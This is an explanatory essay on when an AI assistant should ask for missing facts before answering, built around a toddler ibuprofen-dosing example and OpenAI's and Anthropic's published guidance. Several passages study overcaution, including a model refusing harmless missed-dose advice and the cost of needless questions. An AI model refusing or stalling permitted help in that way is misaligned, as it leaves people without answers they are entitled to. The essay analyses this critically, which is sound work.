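# When an AI assistant should withhold an answer until essential missing information is supplied

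## What it means to withhold an answer until a fact is supplied

People often ask an AI assistant a question but leave out a fact the answer depends on. A tenant might ask how long they have to contest an eviction without saying which state they live in, or a patient might ask whether two medicines are safe together without mentioning that she is pregnant. The assistant can guess the missing fact and answer, decline to answer, or ask for the fact before answering. A *gate* is one or more questions that the user must answer before the assistant gives the requested answer. Pharmacists and lawyers ask such questions every day, and developers of AI assistants have to decide when an assistant should too.

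For example, a parent might ask how much liquid ibuprofen to give a toddler without mentioning the child's weight or the strength of the medicine.

### How far a guessed dose can be off

Ibuprofen relieves pain and fever, and parents can buy it without a prescription. The dose depends on body weight. Alqahtani, Shati and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Caregiver Dosing of Acetaminophen and Ibuprofen for Febrile Children*, counted 5 to 10 milligrams per kilogram (mg/kg) as correct, following a standard paediatric handbook. Parents pour millilitres, though, so the figure this parent wants is

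volume (mL) = dose (mg/kg) × weight (kg) ÷ strength (mg/mL)

and the request leaves out both the weight and the strength.

American shops sell children's ibuprofen liquid in two strengths, sometimes in similar-looking cartons. According to a consumer safety notice, *Don’t mix up concentrated “ibuprofen infant drops” with “children’s ibuprofen”*, infant drops contain 50 mg in 1.25 mL (40 mg/mL) and children's liquid contains 100 mg in 5 mL (20 mg/mL). In Britain, the NHS's *How and when to give ibuprofen for children* lists a standard liquid with 100 mg in 5 mL and a stronger one, for children of seven and over, with 200 mg in 5 mL. A toddler's family may have the stronger liquid at home if there is an older child.

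Suppose the assistant just answers "5 mL". This is a sensible guess, since KidsHealth, an American site for parents, lists 5 mL of children's liquid for a child of 24 to 35 lb, and the NHS lists the same for ages one to three. The table shows what the child would get. The weights are the averages that Alqahtani and colleagues measured in an emergency department, plus a light and a heavy child one standard deviation away.

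| Child | Weight | 5 mL of children's liquid | 5 mL of infant drops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light, aged 1–2 | 9.1 kg | 11.0 mg/kg | 22.0 mg/kg |
| Average, aged 1–2 | 11.2 kg | 8.9 mg/kg | 17.9 mg/kg |
| Average, aged 2–4 | 14.6 kg | 6.8 mg/kg | 13.7 mg/kg |
| Heavy, aged 2–4 | 17.4 kg | 5.7 mg/kg | 11.5 mg/kg |

The child's weight matters less here than which bottle the parent has. With children's liquid, 5 mL gives every child in the table a dose within the 5 to 10 mg/kg range or just above it, which is presumably why the NHS can dose toddlers by age. The same volume of infant drops puts all four children over the range, and the lightest gets more than twice its upper limit. If the assistant instead assumes infant drops and answers 1.875 mL (the KidsHealth figure for 18 to 23 lb), but the parent pours children's liquid, an average one-year-old gets 3.3 mg/kg, which is too little.

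A single ibuprofen dose of 22 mg/kg will probably not injure anyone. *The Risk of Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs in Pediatric Medicine*, a review article, describes severe poisoning as uncommon below a total of 100 mg/kg over a course of treatment. But parents repeat doses, and two in a day exceed the daily maximum of 40 mg/kg in the American prescribing label (reproduced in PrescriberPoint's *Get your patient on Ibuprofen*). A fifth dose brings the total above 100 mg/kg. The review also mentions kidney injury at lower totals in dehydrated children, and a feverish toddler who refuses to drink may well be dehydrated.

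Ordinary hospital software has made this mistake. In one case from the safety notice, a doctor prescribed 70 mg for an 11-month-old, and the hospital's computer converted that to 3.5 mL, using the strength of children's liquid. The mother bought infant drops, so the baby got 140 mg per dose, but came to no harm. In another case, the mother of a 13-month-old went home with instructions to give 4.3 mL when she usually gave 1.85 mL. She rang the hospital, and a nurse withheld the amount until the mother had confirmed which bottle she had.

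An *essential fact* is a missing fact whose plausible values lead to answers that differ in a way that matters to the user. The strength of the syrup qualifies, but its flavour does not. Weight qualifies near the edge of a dosing range (KidsHealth's listed dose rises to 7.5 mL at 36 lb).

### Seven ways to respond

| Response | Sample reply to the parent |
| --- | --- |
| Answer on a silent assumption | "Give 5 mL every 6 to 8 hours, as needed." |
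| Give a conditional answer | "For a child of 24 to 35 lb, and a bottle marked 100 mg per 5 mL, give 5 mL. Infant drops are twice as strong, so don't use this figure for them." |
| Answer and ask alongside | "Probably 5 mL. What strength is printed on the bottle, and what does your child weigh? I'll check the figure." |
| Ask first (the gate) | "What strength is printed on the bottle, and what does your child weigh? With those two I can give you the amount in mL." |
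| Look the fact up | "The clinic recorded 12.4 kg last week, and the photo you sent shows 100 mg per 5 mL. Give 5 mL." |
| Hand over to a person | "Please ring a pharmacist, with the bottle in your hand. They will want its strength and your child's weight." |
| Refuse | "I can't advise on medicine doses for children." |

A *clarifying question* is any question the assistant asks to learn a missing fact or the intended meaning, whether or not it withholds the answer. The assistant can use the same words to ask alongside an answer or before giving one, but a parent who has already been told "probably 5 mL" can pour that amount and ignore the question.

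A *conditional answer* is given immediately and either states its assumption or explains what follows in each case. It works best when there are few cases. *MTRAG-UN* (2026), a benchmark of conversations in which a model answers from retrieved documents, offers a rule of thumb. With two or three possibilities, the model should briefly describe or answer each one and then ask which applies; with four to eight, it should only list them; with more, it should ask an open question. A reply can easily cover two bottle strengths, but adding six weight bands would turn it into a dosing chart in which the parent has to find the right row.

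Published guidance can also reduce what an assistant needs to ask. In its *Ibuprofen Dosing Table for Fever and Pain*, the American Academy of Pediatrics tells parents to go by weight, or by age if they do not know the weight, so an assistant need not insist on a weight. There is no comparable fallback for the medicine's concentration, which parents rarely know offhand. In the Saudi survey by Alqahtani and colleagues, 93% of caregivers could not give the concentration of the medicine they had used (mostly acetaminophen, but the problem is the same for ibuprofen). Parents can read it off the label if prompted to look. Withholding the answer until they supply the concentration prompts them to do so, and so does a conditional answer, provided they read past the first number.

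An assistant that can look the fact up doesn't have to ask the user for it. *EHR-MCP* (2025) connected a language model to a hospital's records, and one of its tasks was to fetch a patient's latest body weight, which doctors need for dosing antimicrobial drugs. An assistant on a parent's phone seldom has such a record, and a toddler's weight from last winter is out of date. The assistant can also refer the parent to a person, as the NHS advises when parents are unsure of the dose. Developers publish defaults for choosing among these responses. OpenAI's default, as quoted in *SpecEval* (2025), leans towards attempting an answer and mentioning what would improve it.

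*Under-asking* is the error of answering when an essential fact is missing, as with the bare "5 mL", and *over-asking* is the error of asking when the fact would not change the answer. A gate also risks *abandonment*, where the user leaves after the question and before the answer. A parent with a feverish, crying child at night may leave and then guess the dose.

### How a gate differs from a refusal

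The parent has no dose yet whether the assistant gates its answer or refuses. But only when it gates the answer does the assistant tell the parent what information it needs before it can answer. *It Depends* (2025), a study of how models handle unclear references, makes this distinction in its scoring by counting a reply as a refusal only if the assistant declines and asks no follow-up question.

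That rule classifies a reply by its form, which is not quite enough, because an assistant could ask for the weight, receive it, and then decline anyway. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) bases the choice between asking and abstaining on what the model can answer. Under one of its test prompts, the model should ask if at least two plausible readings of the question lead to different answers that it can reliably give, and abstain if it can reliably answer none of them. The prompt concerns readings of a question, but the rule also applies to missing facts. A model that cannot reliably give a toddler's ibuprofen dose should refer the parent to someone who can, rather than ask what the toddler weighs.

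Some refusals appear to be caution about missing facts even though no essential fact is missing. *AMARIS* (2026), which describes a system for revising the scoring rules used in training models, gives an example. A user had missed one dose of amoxicillin, an antibiotic, and asked whether to double the next. The model declined to advise and sent the user to a doctor or pharmacist. The scoring rules at that point rewarded caution when context was missing, and listed the patient's age, kidney disease, pregnancy and other medicines among the things a model might lack. The better reply was that the user should take the missed dose on remembering it, skip it if the next was nearly due, and not double up. That reply needed none of the listed facts, so withholding it until the user supplied them would have been over-asking.

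### Why a missing fact is hard to notice

An *ambiguous request* has more than one possible meaning. If the parent had asked "how much ibuprofen can she have?", the question could have meant in one dose or in one day. An *underspecified request*, like the original question about the toddler, has a clear meaning but lacks facts that the assistant needs to answer it. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why a missing fact is harder to notice than ambiguity. The competing meanings of an ambiguous request are present in its wording, so ambiguity "tends to declare itself". A missing fact leaves no trace in the wording, and a model can assume a value for it and answer confidently.

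(The terminology varies between papers. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, call both kinds underspecified, so a question about "the Giants", who might be a football or a baseball team, counts alongside "what's the capital?". Their estimate that 16% to over 50% of questions in common test sets are underspecified therefore isn't a rate of missing facts.)

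Huang, Zhang and colleagues also give a formal definition. They treat a request as a set of variables linked by rules, in which some values are known and one variable is the target. The request is underspecified if the known values still allow more than one value of the target. A set of unknown variables is sufficient if learning their values would settle the target, whatever those values are. The size of the smallest sufficient set, *k*, measures how much is missing. For the parent, once the dose per kilogram is settled, *k* is 2, because weight and strength together determine the volume and neither does alone. This definition is stricter than that of an essential fact above, because it treats 5.0 mL and 5.2 mL as different answers even though the difference is too small to justify asking the parent a question.

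The user is usually no better than the model at spotting what is missing. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks for AI agents, notes that users may not know which details are necessary. In the Saudi survey, 57.6% of caregivers said the dose depends on the child's temperature, and only 13.6% said it depends on weight. Temperature can affect the dose (for children under two, the American prescribing label sets 5 mg/kg below 102.5°F and 10 mg/kg at or above it), but it cannot replace weight. A parent who believes the dose depends on temperature would volunteer the temperature and think the question complete.

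In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, a system that searches the literature and writes a long report with citations. In 176 of the 203 cases in which a researcher reworded a question after seeing an answer, the new wording added information, most often about the question's scope, such as a period or a population. The sample is tiny, and studying reworded questions favours those that went badly, but the result suggests that people often discover what they left out by seeing the wrong answer.

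The wrong answer may also look correct. When Wen and colleagues removed such details from test questions, the agents' reports met the original need less well, but their citations supported their claims about as well as before, so checking the sources would not have exposed the problem. It would not help the parent either, since "5 mL" matches two reputable charts. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026) tested models on over-the-counter dosing and found the lowest average accuracy, 43.4%, on questions with missing dosing information.

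### Two purposes of a gate

Any reasonable answer about the bottle's strength and the child's weight leads to a dose and changes only the amount. Other facts, such as the child's age, determine whether the assistant should give a dose at all. The American Academy of Pediatrics advises against ibuprofen under six months unless the child's doctor recommends it, and KidsHealth tells parents to get a doctor's approval for any child under two. The NHS lists doses from three months for babies over 5 kg. An assistant following this guidance would tell the British parent of an 18-month-old "5 mL" and the American parent "ask your doctor first", so it also needs to know the country.

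A *red flag* is a symptom or circumstance that signals possible danger and changes the advice at once, so it comes before either kind of question. KidsHealth gives the example of a baby three months or younger with a rectal temperature of 38°C or more, whose parents should call a doctor or go to an emergency room right away. Triage (sorting patients by urgency) ends in a *disposition*, a recommended level of care ranging from self-care to an ambulance. The fever changes this baby's disposition from self-care at home to immediate medical care. An assistant that kept asking about the bottle and then suggested a dose at home would *under-triage* the baby, meaning it would recommend less urgent care than the baby needs.

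Separating correctness from permission matters because users behave differently under each. When the assistant asks for the strength of the medicine in the bottle, the parent wants to answer correctly, and any error will come from haste or a misread label. When it asks whether a doctor has approved the medicine, the parent can see which reply will get the assistant to give a dose, and the assistant can't check whether that reply is true. *Gaming* is giving an untrue answer to a gate to get the result one wants.

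Age can determine both whether the assistant gives a dose and how large the dose is, so a parent who misstates it to get an answer can also get the wrong dose. Suppose an American parent learns that children under two need a doctor's approval, and says that a 22-month-old of unknown weight is two. The age-based dose on the KidsHealth charts then rises from 75 mg to 100 mg.

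## Choosing a default: answer first or ask first

Developers can't write a rule for every missing fact, so they give their models a default. The assistant can answer on a stated assumption and let the user correct it, or it can ask before answering. OpenAI has chosen answering first as the default for most requests and explains it in the *Model Spec*, its public description of how its models should behave.

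### OpenAI's rule and its examples

In the 27 October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. The model should first look for the missing information in the conversation, the user's files or the web, and ask only if it is still uncertain. Usually it "should take a stab at fulfilling the request" and mention what further information would help. The exceptions are when the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious and when the request is too ambiguous or difficult to attempt with the information available.

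The rule is a "guideline", the lowest of the Spec's five levels of authority, so developers and users can override it, even through context alone. A pharmacy that builds a dosing assistant on one of OpenAI's models can therefore instruct it to ask for the medicine's strength every time.

These are some of the Spec's examples.

| Request | Reply OpenAI accepts | Reply OpenAI rejects |
| --- | --- | --- |
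| Help with a Valentine's card for the user's husband | Asks about the tone and any special memories | Writes a generic card |
| Popular colleges in Rochester | Lists colleges in Rochester, New York, and invites a correction | Asks whether the user means New York or Minnesota |
| The roster of "the giants" | Asks which of three teams, or gives the San Francisco roster if it remembers that the user is a fan | Gives the San Francisco roster with nothing to go on |
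| What a pill is for, with a blurry photo of the bottle | Asks for the name of the medicine | Guesses ibuprofen, or just declines |
| What is wrong with a user who gets dizzy on standing up quickly | Explains the usual cause and when to see a doctor | Diagnoses orthostatic hypotension (a drop in blood pressure on standing) |

Three of the accepted replies are gates, but only the one about the pill bottle protects the user from harm. The bottle could contain any of thousands of medicines, so a conditional answer is impractical. A user who believes a wrong guess might take the wrong pill. The user can probably identify the medicine by reading the label.

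A bad Valentine's card harms nobody, but OpenAI objects in its Model Spec to a generic one because it "would not really advance the conversation". This is debatable, since the user could edit a draft. In another of the Spec's examples, a bakery wants a tweet about a Mother's Day sale, and the model writes three versions and then asks about the brand. The order presumably differs because the bakery has already supplied the main fact (40% off), while the Valentine's user hasn't yet shared the memories a good card would draw on.

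The requests about Rochester and the Giants are both ambiguous, and OpenAI doesn't explain why it treats them differently. It's probably because one Rochester is a much better guess than the others, whereas the Giants could easily be the baseball team or the football team. The accepted Rochester reply also mentions that there are other Rochesters, while the rejected Giants reply doesn't mention another team.

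The dizziness question falls under a separate rule that the model should give medical information without definitive advice. The accepted reply includes no questions, although the user's age or medicines could change the advice. It works like a conditional answer, listing dehydration, certain medicines and heart or nerve conditions as possible causes and recommending a doctor if the dizziness is sudden, frequent or severe. The user has to work out which parts apply. For example, someone who started a new blood pressure tablet last week has to recognize it as one of the "certain medications" in the list.

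OpenAI forbids its models from ever asking about a user's intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. If someone asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, the model should calculate it, and asking whether the person plans to build the bomb counts as a violation. The question would achieve little anyway, since the assistant can't verify the reply. The ban covers only questions about intent, so a model may still ask how old a child is.

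### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI published a new edition of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. It reorganises the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports from the changelog that the company also removed most of its detailed style rules. The 2025 edition had a separate chapter for style rules, and the rule on clarifying questions was not in it.

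The current edition keeps the general approach, judging by Mowshowitz's comparison of the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). If a question is ambiguous, the model should cover every likely meaning where it can, and otherwise seek clarification or offer a safer alternative. It should also check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection. Mowshowitz considers the two editions similar in philosophy and in practice. The examples in the table come from the 2025 edition, though, so a designer should check them against the current text before relying on them.

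### Anthropic's approach and OpenAI's advice to developers

Anthropic leaves more to the judgement of its model, Claude. Askell and Carlsmith explain in *Claude's Constitution* that the company generally prefers cultivating good judgement to imposing strict rules. Anthropic wants Claude to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. That instruction helps with the question about the Giants, but it doesn't obviously cover the tenant who leaves out the state, because the tenant's question isn't ambiguous.

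Askell and Carlsmith identify circumstances in which rules work better than judgement, including when errors are so costly that predictability becomes critical, when the model's judgement may not be robust enough, and when flexibility would invite manipulation. Children's doses arguably meet the first condition, and questions about permission, such as whether a doctor has approved the medicine, arguably meet the last. So even under Anthropic's approach, there is a case for giving a dosing assistant an explicit rule to withhold its answer until it has the essential information.

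They also warn that training on rigid rules can have side effects. If Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help with emotional topics, even when this didn't serve the person, Claude might generalise that it cares more about covering itself than about the user. A model trained to insist on the patient's weight before discussing any medicine might pick up a similar defensive habit, although this extrapolates from their example.

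OpenAI's prompting guidance for developers is more concrete. It suggests that the model respond to an unclear question by asking one to three clarifying questions or by offering labelled interpretations, which are a form of conditional answer. The toddler's dose depends on two missing facts, so the model could ask for both within that limit. The developer still has to decide which of the two responses the model should use.

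### The case for answering first

Asking a clarifying question first delays every user, even though a wrong guess would inconvenience only some of them. Suppose nine in ten people who ask about Rochester mean the one in New York. Asking first would save one person from having to correct the assistant, but it would make the other nine answer a needless question.

An answer also gives the user something to correct. The researchers in Wen and colleagues' study often added details after seeing an answer, though perhaps they could have supplied them earlier if asked. Someone who can't describe the tone they want for a Valentine's card may recognise it in a draft.

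But this depends on the user noticing the error before acting on it. A Minnesotan who receives a list of colleges in New York will notice immediately, but a parent with infant drops sees nothing odd about "5 mL", and a tenant is unlikely to recognise another state's deadline as wrong.

### The case for asking first

Asking first protects the parent and the tenant because they don't yet have a wrong answer to act on. The Spec contains some support for this. OpenAI ranks a confident right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and finally a confident wrong answer. By this ranking, a wrong answer with a caveat is worse than silence. A gate leaves the user without an answer for a moment, and usually a right answer follows. If the guess would probably be wrong and the user couldn't tell, OpenAI's own ranking favours asking. (How probable it has to be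 depends on the stakes, which the next section puts into numbers.)

### Irreversible acts

Answering first is hardest to justify when someone will act on the answer and can't undo the result. OpenAI's examples of irreversible mistakes are a financial transaction and a text meant for the user's spouse that goes to an ex. In both, the assistant itself might cause the harm. Advice can also cause irreversible harm if it leads the user to give the wrong dose or miss a court deadline. Stating the assumption behind an answer helps only if the user reads and checks it.

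Asking first can also cause irreversible harm by delaying the answer. In another of the Spec's examples, a user reports a strong smell of gas in the kitchen and asks what to do first. The accepted reply suggests leaving immediately and then contacting the emergency services or the gas provider. Asking what kind of stove the user has before giving this advice would keep them in the kitchen longer. The smell is a warning sign, and the advice to leave doesn't depend on any missing fact.

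Sometimes the assistant can avoid the problem by assuming the most cautious value. When a user on a video call asks how to use a chainsaw, OpenAI has the model say that it will assume the user is a beginner, and recommend professional guidance. If the user is a forester, not much is lost. This approach works when one assumption is safe for everybody, but it doesn't suit ibuprofen well, because assuming the stronger liquid can lead to an underdose.

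### Users who do not know which facts matter

An assistant that answers first can still help these users, but only if it names the missing fact. A parent who thinks the dose depends on temperature won't know to check the medicine's concentration after reading "Let me know if you'd like a more tailored answer." The assistant can prompt that check by adding "This assumes a bottle marked 100 mg per 5 mL."

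Asking first has an advantage here, since the question names the missing fact. But the user may be unable to supply it, and an assistant that insists on it is in effect refusing to answer. The assistant needs a fallback for "I don't know", such as dosing a child by age when the parent has no scales.

Asking the wrong questions can give users false confidence. A user who has answered two questions may reasonably assume that the assistant has checked everything important. If it asked about the child's weight and temperature but not the concentration on the medicine bottle, the parent may trust "5 mL" more than if the assistant had guessed. A conditional answer reduces this risk because the user can see its assumptions.

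### Automated pipelines

In an automated pipeline, a program sends the request and uses the output directly, so there may be nobody to answer a question. OpenAI therefore encourages clarifying questions only in interactive settings. Elsewhere, the model should go ahead despite some ambiguity. In the Spec's example, a developer asks for Python code to be translated into JavaScript, with only valid code as output. The right translation depends on where the code will run. The accepted reply assumes Node.js, a common environment for running JavaScript outside a browser, and states this assumption in a code comment. A reply that asked about the environment in English would not be valid JavaScript, so the program could not use it.

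This is sensible for translating code, since a developer can read the comment and a wrong guess will probably show up as an error, but it is dangerous for doses. The hospital computer behind the baby's double dose of ibuprofen also carried on without data on the bottle's strength.

A developer can design the pipeline so that the model can report a missing fact. OpenAI describes an application in which the model can respond only by calling functions, one of which passes a clarifying question to the user. A dosing pipeline with no user present could include a "strength missing" output field that sends the case to a pharmacist, so that the model can withhold the dose without breaking the program.

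### Long agent tasks

Agents are assistants that carry out tasks in many steps, often while the user is doing something else. This makes both unnecessary questions and wrong guesses more harmful. A question may leave the agent idle for hours, and a wrong guess at the start can spoil all the later work that depends on it.

OpenAI has the agent and the user agree on a "scope of autonomy", which covers what the agent may do, what it may spend, and when it must pause. In one example, a user asks an agent to plan and book a business trip to London. The agent first lists the dates, the hotel area, a budget of $4,000 and its assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights. It then asks whether this is right, so the user can correct several guesses in one reply before the agent spends any money. After that, the agent can take steps the task logically requires without asking again, but it should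 ask before doing anything the request doesn't clearly imply.

OpenAI also warns against pausing too often, because confirming trivial steps "could habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". A user in that habit would probably approve a serious mistake too.

An agent can sometimes make wrong guesses less harmful instead of asking more questions. When a user wants old promotional emails deleted, OpenAI has the agent propose archiving them, so that the user can recover any it chose wrongly. The agent also offers to show the user a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from them. Answering first requires that the user can correct a guess later, and archiving allows this.

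An assistant can also show its plan upfront and let the user adjust it mid-response. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, as doing this, and present it as a way to get the right result without additional turns. A plan can replace a question only if the user is watching and can recognise a bad assumption in it.

The October 2026 revision matters most for agents. The 2025 edition put the rule on controlling side effects, especially irreversible ones, at the root level, where neither developers nor users could override it. OpenAI has moved it to the user level, so users can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but also relays an assessment by Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that it makes no functional difference given what users could already do. Developers' instructions still outrank users' instructions, so a developer who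 wants an agent always to pause before a particular act, such as a payment, should write that into the developer instructions.

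## Working out when a question is worth its cost

A developer who wants to go beyond a general default has to weigh a few seconds of every parent's time against a small chance of a double dose. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, lets the developer compare the two on a common scale. Its central idea here is the *value of information*, which is how much better a decision turns out, on average, if the person making it learns a fact first.

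### What a fact is worth

Suppose an assistant's default answer to the parent of the feverish toddler is 5 mL. Asking which bottle the parent has is of some value, because the reply could change that answer. If the parent has children's liquid, the answer stays at 5 mL, but if they have infant drops, it changes to 2.5 mL, which contains the same 100 mg. Asking about the medicine's flavour has no value, because no reply would change the answer.

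The question therefore helps only parents who have infant drops. If they make up 5% of the parents who ask, and the default answer does each of them 100 units of harm (both numbers are invented), the question prevents at most 5 units of harm per parent on average, however well the developer words it.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the general formula. Let V be the expected result of the best answer the assistant can give with what it knows. For a question with possible replies *y*,

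value of the question = Σ P(*y*) × V(after *y*) − V(now)

In the example, V(now) is −5. After a truthful reply, the assistant can give every parent the right volume, so V rises to 0 and the question is worth 5. The assistant should ask only if this value exceeds the cost of asking. *Act or Clarify* (2026), which applies the same theory to human conversation, describes the value of complete information as expected regret, the loss a person risks by acting on the best available guess. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a question, because a person can be very unsure about something that hardly matters.

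*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) restates a classic proof that free information never makes the expected result worse, because whoever receives it can ignore it and do what they would have done anyway. The proof assumes that asking leaves all the original options open. Withholding an answer until the user replies breaks that assumption, because a parent who closes the app at the question gets no answer. Withholding can therefore do harm even if every reply users give is accurate.

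A user's reply can also tell the assistant a lot without helping it do the task. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more, even if the assistant is equally unsure about both.

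Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the two aims in an experiment with simulated users and ambiguous questions. One version of their assistant chose questions for their expected effect on the answer, and another chose them to reduce uncertainty about what the user meant. With a small Llama model, the first version scored 0.537 out of 1 for correctness after an average of 1.9 questions. The second needed an average of 5.3 questions to match that score.

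### Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds

Doctors make a similar choice when they decide whether to order a test. When no test is available, treatment is the better choice if the probability of disease exceeds L/(L + B), where B is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and L is the loss from treating someone who doesn't. If the benefit is four times the loss, the doctor should treat anyone whose probability of disease is above 20%.

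In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for decisions where a test is available. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. The test is worth doing only between the two thresholds, where its result can change the decision.

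Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, write the thresholds as follows, with some symbols changed here:

testing threshold = ((1 − Sp)L + t) ÷ ((1 − Sp)L + Se × B)

test-treatment threshold = (Sp × L − t) ÷ (Sp × L + (1 − Se)B)

Se is the test's sensitivity (the share of sick people it detects), Sp is its specificity (the share of healthy people it clears), and t is the cost and harm of the test itself.

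European heart specialists published guidelines with a rule of this kind in 2013. The guidelines advised against testing for stable coronary artery disease when its probability was below 15%, and advised diagnosing it without a non-invasive test when the probability was above 85%. The non-invasive tests had a sensitivity and specificity of about 85%. Böttcher and Felder point out that the rule leaves out the cost of testing and assumes that B equals L. The formulas give 15% and 85% under those assumptions. If the cost of the test is a tenth of the benefit of treatment, the range in which testing is worthwhile narrows to between 25% and 75%. At 35% of the benefit, the range disappears and the test is never worth doing.

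Doing neither can be right more often than people expect. In their prostate cancer example, Böttcher and Felder assume that the benefit of a biopsy is about four times its loss, which makes testing worthwhile when the probability of cancer is between roughly 10% and 50%. Even at 75, a German man's ten-year risk is 6.7%, so on these assumptions he shouldn't have any of the tests they studied.

For an assistant, the question takes the place of the test, and a false reply is like a wrong result. The upper threshold is easy to overlook. If nearly all parents using an app had infant drops, the developer should change the default to 2.5 mL rather than ask everyone. A gate is useful when the assistant can't safely assume either value.

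### Horvitz on acting, asking and doing nothing

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research applied similar reasoning to software in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). The paper describes LookOut, a program that read a user's incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule an appointment. LookOut could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in the details.

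Suppose, for illustration, that the right action scores 1 and the wrong one 0, whether the mistake is opening an unwanted calendar or failing to open a wanted one. Asking scores 0.8 whether or not the user wants the calendar, because they get the right result after a small interruption. LookOut should then do nothing if the probability that the user wants the calendar is below 20%, ask if it is between 20% and 80%, and open the calendar if it is above 80%. If the user is busy and the interruption lowers the score for asking to 0.6, LookOut should ask only between 40% and 60%.

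Horvitz expected these scores to change with the situation. An unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, and failing to act is worse when the user is in a hurry. LookOut also let users set the thresholds.

Four of his twelve design principles matter most when deciding whether to withhold an answer. Software should weigh the benefits and drawbacks of acting under uncertainty. It should use dialogue to resolve the uncertainties that matter, while considering the burden of bothering people needlessly. It should limit the harm from wrong guesses, and its help should be only as precise as its knowledge allows. For example, when LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it displayed the whole week. An assistant could similarly tell the tenant who left out the state that deadlines vary and can be short, and that the court papers need attention today.

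Unlike a gated assistant, LookOut offered a service nobody had requested, so a user who ignored its question lost little, and the program withdrew. The user of a gated assistant has requested the answer and may badly need it, so deciding whether to use a gate has to take into account what happens to people who leave.

### A rule for gates

Six quantities are enough for a simple version of the comparison. The values in the table are invented, and their units are arbitrary.

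| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p | Chance that the missing fact makes the default answer harmful | 5% |
| H | Harm to a user who acts on that answer | 100 |
| c | Cost to each user of being asked | 0.5 |
| a | Share of users who leave when asked | 20% |
| A | Average loss to each user who leaves | 8 |
| f | Share of affected users who reply falsely | 10% |

"Affected" users are those for whom the default answer would be harmful, such as parents with infant drops. If the assistant answers immediately, the average cost per user is

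pH

If it gates the answer, everyone bears the cost c, and the users who leave add aA. Among those who stay, the gate protects affected users unless they reply falsely, in which case they get the harmful answer anyway. The average cost is

c + aA + (1 − a)fpH

With the invented values, answering immediately costs 5 and gating costs 0.5 + 1.6 + 0.4 = 2.5, so the gate is better. If p is only 2%, answering costs 2 and gating costs 2.26, so the assistant should answer. The costs are equal when

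p = (c + aA) ÷ (H × (1 − (1 − a)f))

which here is about 2.3%.

Most of the gate's downside in this example comes from users leaving. If the developer could halve the share who leave, the gate would be worthwhile once p reached about 1.4%. Eliminating false replies would lower that threshold only to 2.1%. False replies matter more when users can see which reply will get them the answer, as with a question about a doctor's approval. Even then, at p = 5%, the gate would be better than an immediate answer unless more than about 72% of affected users replied falsely.

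The developer has to set A carefully, because a parent who leaves may call a pharmacist and lose a few minutes, or may guess the dose and get it wrong. Setting A at 8 assumes that leaving is worse, on average, than receiving the unchecked answer, which is rated 5. If most parents who leave find good advice elsewhere, A is smaller and the gate is easier to justify.

H is small when the user can easily notice and correct the mistake, as with a list of colleges in the wrong Rochester. If H is 1, no value of p makes this gate worthwhile, because asking and losing users already costs 2.1. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found a similar effect: when simulated users could correct a wrong answer, the assistant that weighed each question's value relied more on corrections. With the small Llama model, it needed two to four questions and corrections in total, and its answers were about as good as before.

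### Comparing the gate with a conditional answer

Beating an immediate answer isn't enough, because the assistant has other options. A conditional answer such as "5 mL if the bottle is marked 100 mg per 5 mL" withholds nothing, so nobody has to wait for it. But some affected users will miss the condition and pour 5 mL of infant drops. If m is the share of affected users who miss it, and b is the cost to every user of reading the extra words, a conditional answer costs

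pHm + b

If b is 0.2 and p is 5%, the conditional answer is better than the gate as long as fewer than 46% of affected users miss the condition. The next table assumes 30% miss it and keeps the other values unchanged.

| p | Immediate answer | Gate | Conditional answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.00 | 2.18 | 0.50 |
| 2% | 2.00 | 2.26 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 5.00 | 2.50 | 1.70 |
| 10% | 10.00 | 2.90 | 3.20 |
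| 20% | 20.00 | 3.70 | 6.20 |

The conditional answer is now the best choice from about 0.3% to 8.6%, and the gate is best only above that. A developer who compared the gate only with an immediate answer would have introduced it at 2.3%, leaving many users worse off than if they had received an answer with a one-line condition.

The result depends heavily on m, which will vary with the wording. Parents are more likely to notice a condition placed before the number than one in a footnote. A developer could estimate m by giving volunteers a bottle and the assistant's reply, and counting how many measure out the wrong amount. If half of affected users miss the condition, the gate becomes the better choice at about 4.5%. If fewer than 8% miss it, the gate is never the better choice, because 8% of affected users get past the gate by giving a false reply.

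Looking the fact up or referring the user to a pharmacist may be better still. The developer should estimate the harm and inconvenience of those options in the same units, accounting for outdated records and people who never call the pharmacist, and choose the option with the lowest total.

### Several questions: order and stopping

The toddler's dose depends on the child's weight as well as the bottle, and other requests may be missing five or ten facts. The developer then has to decide which question the assistant should ask first and when it should stop asking.

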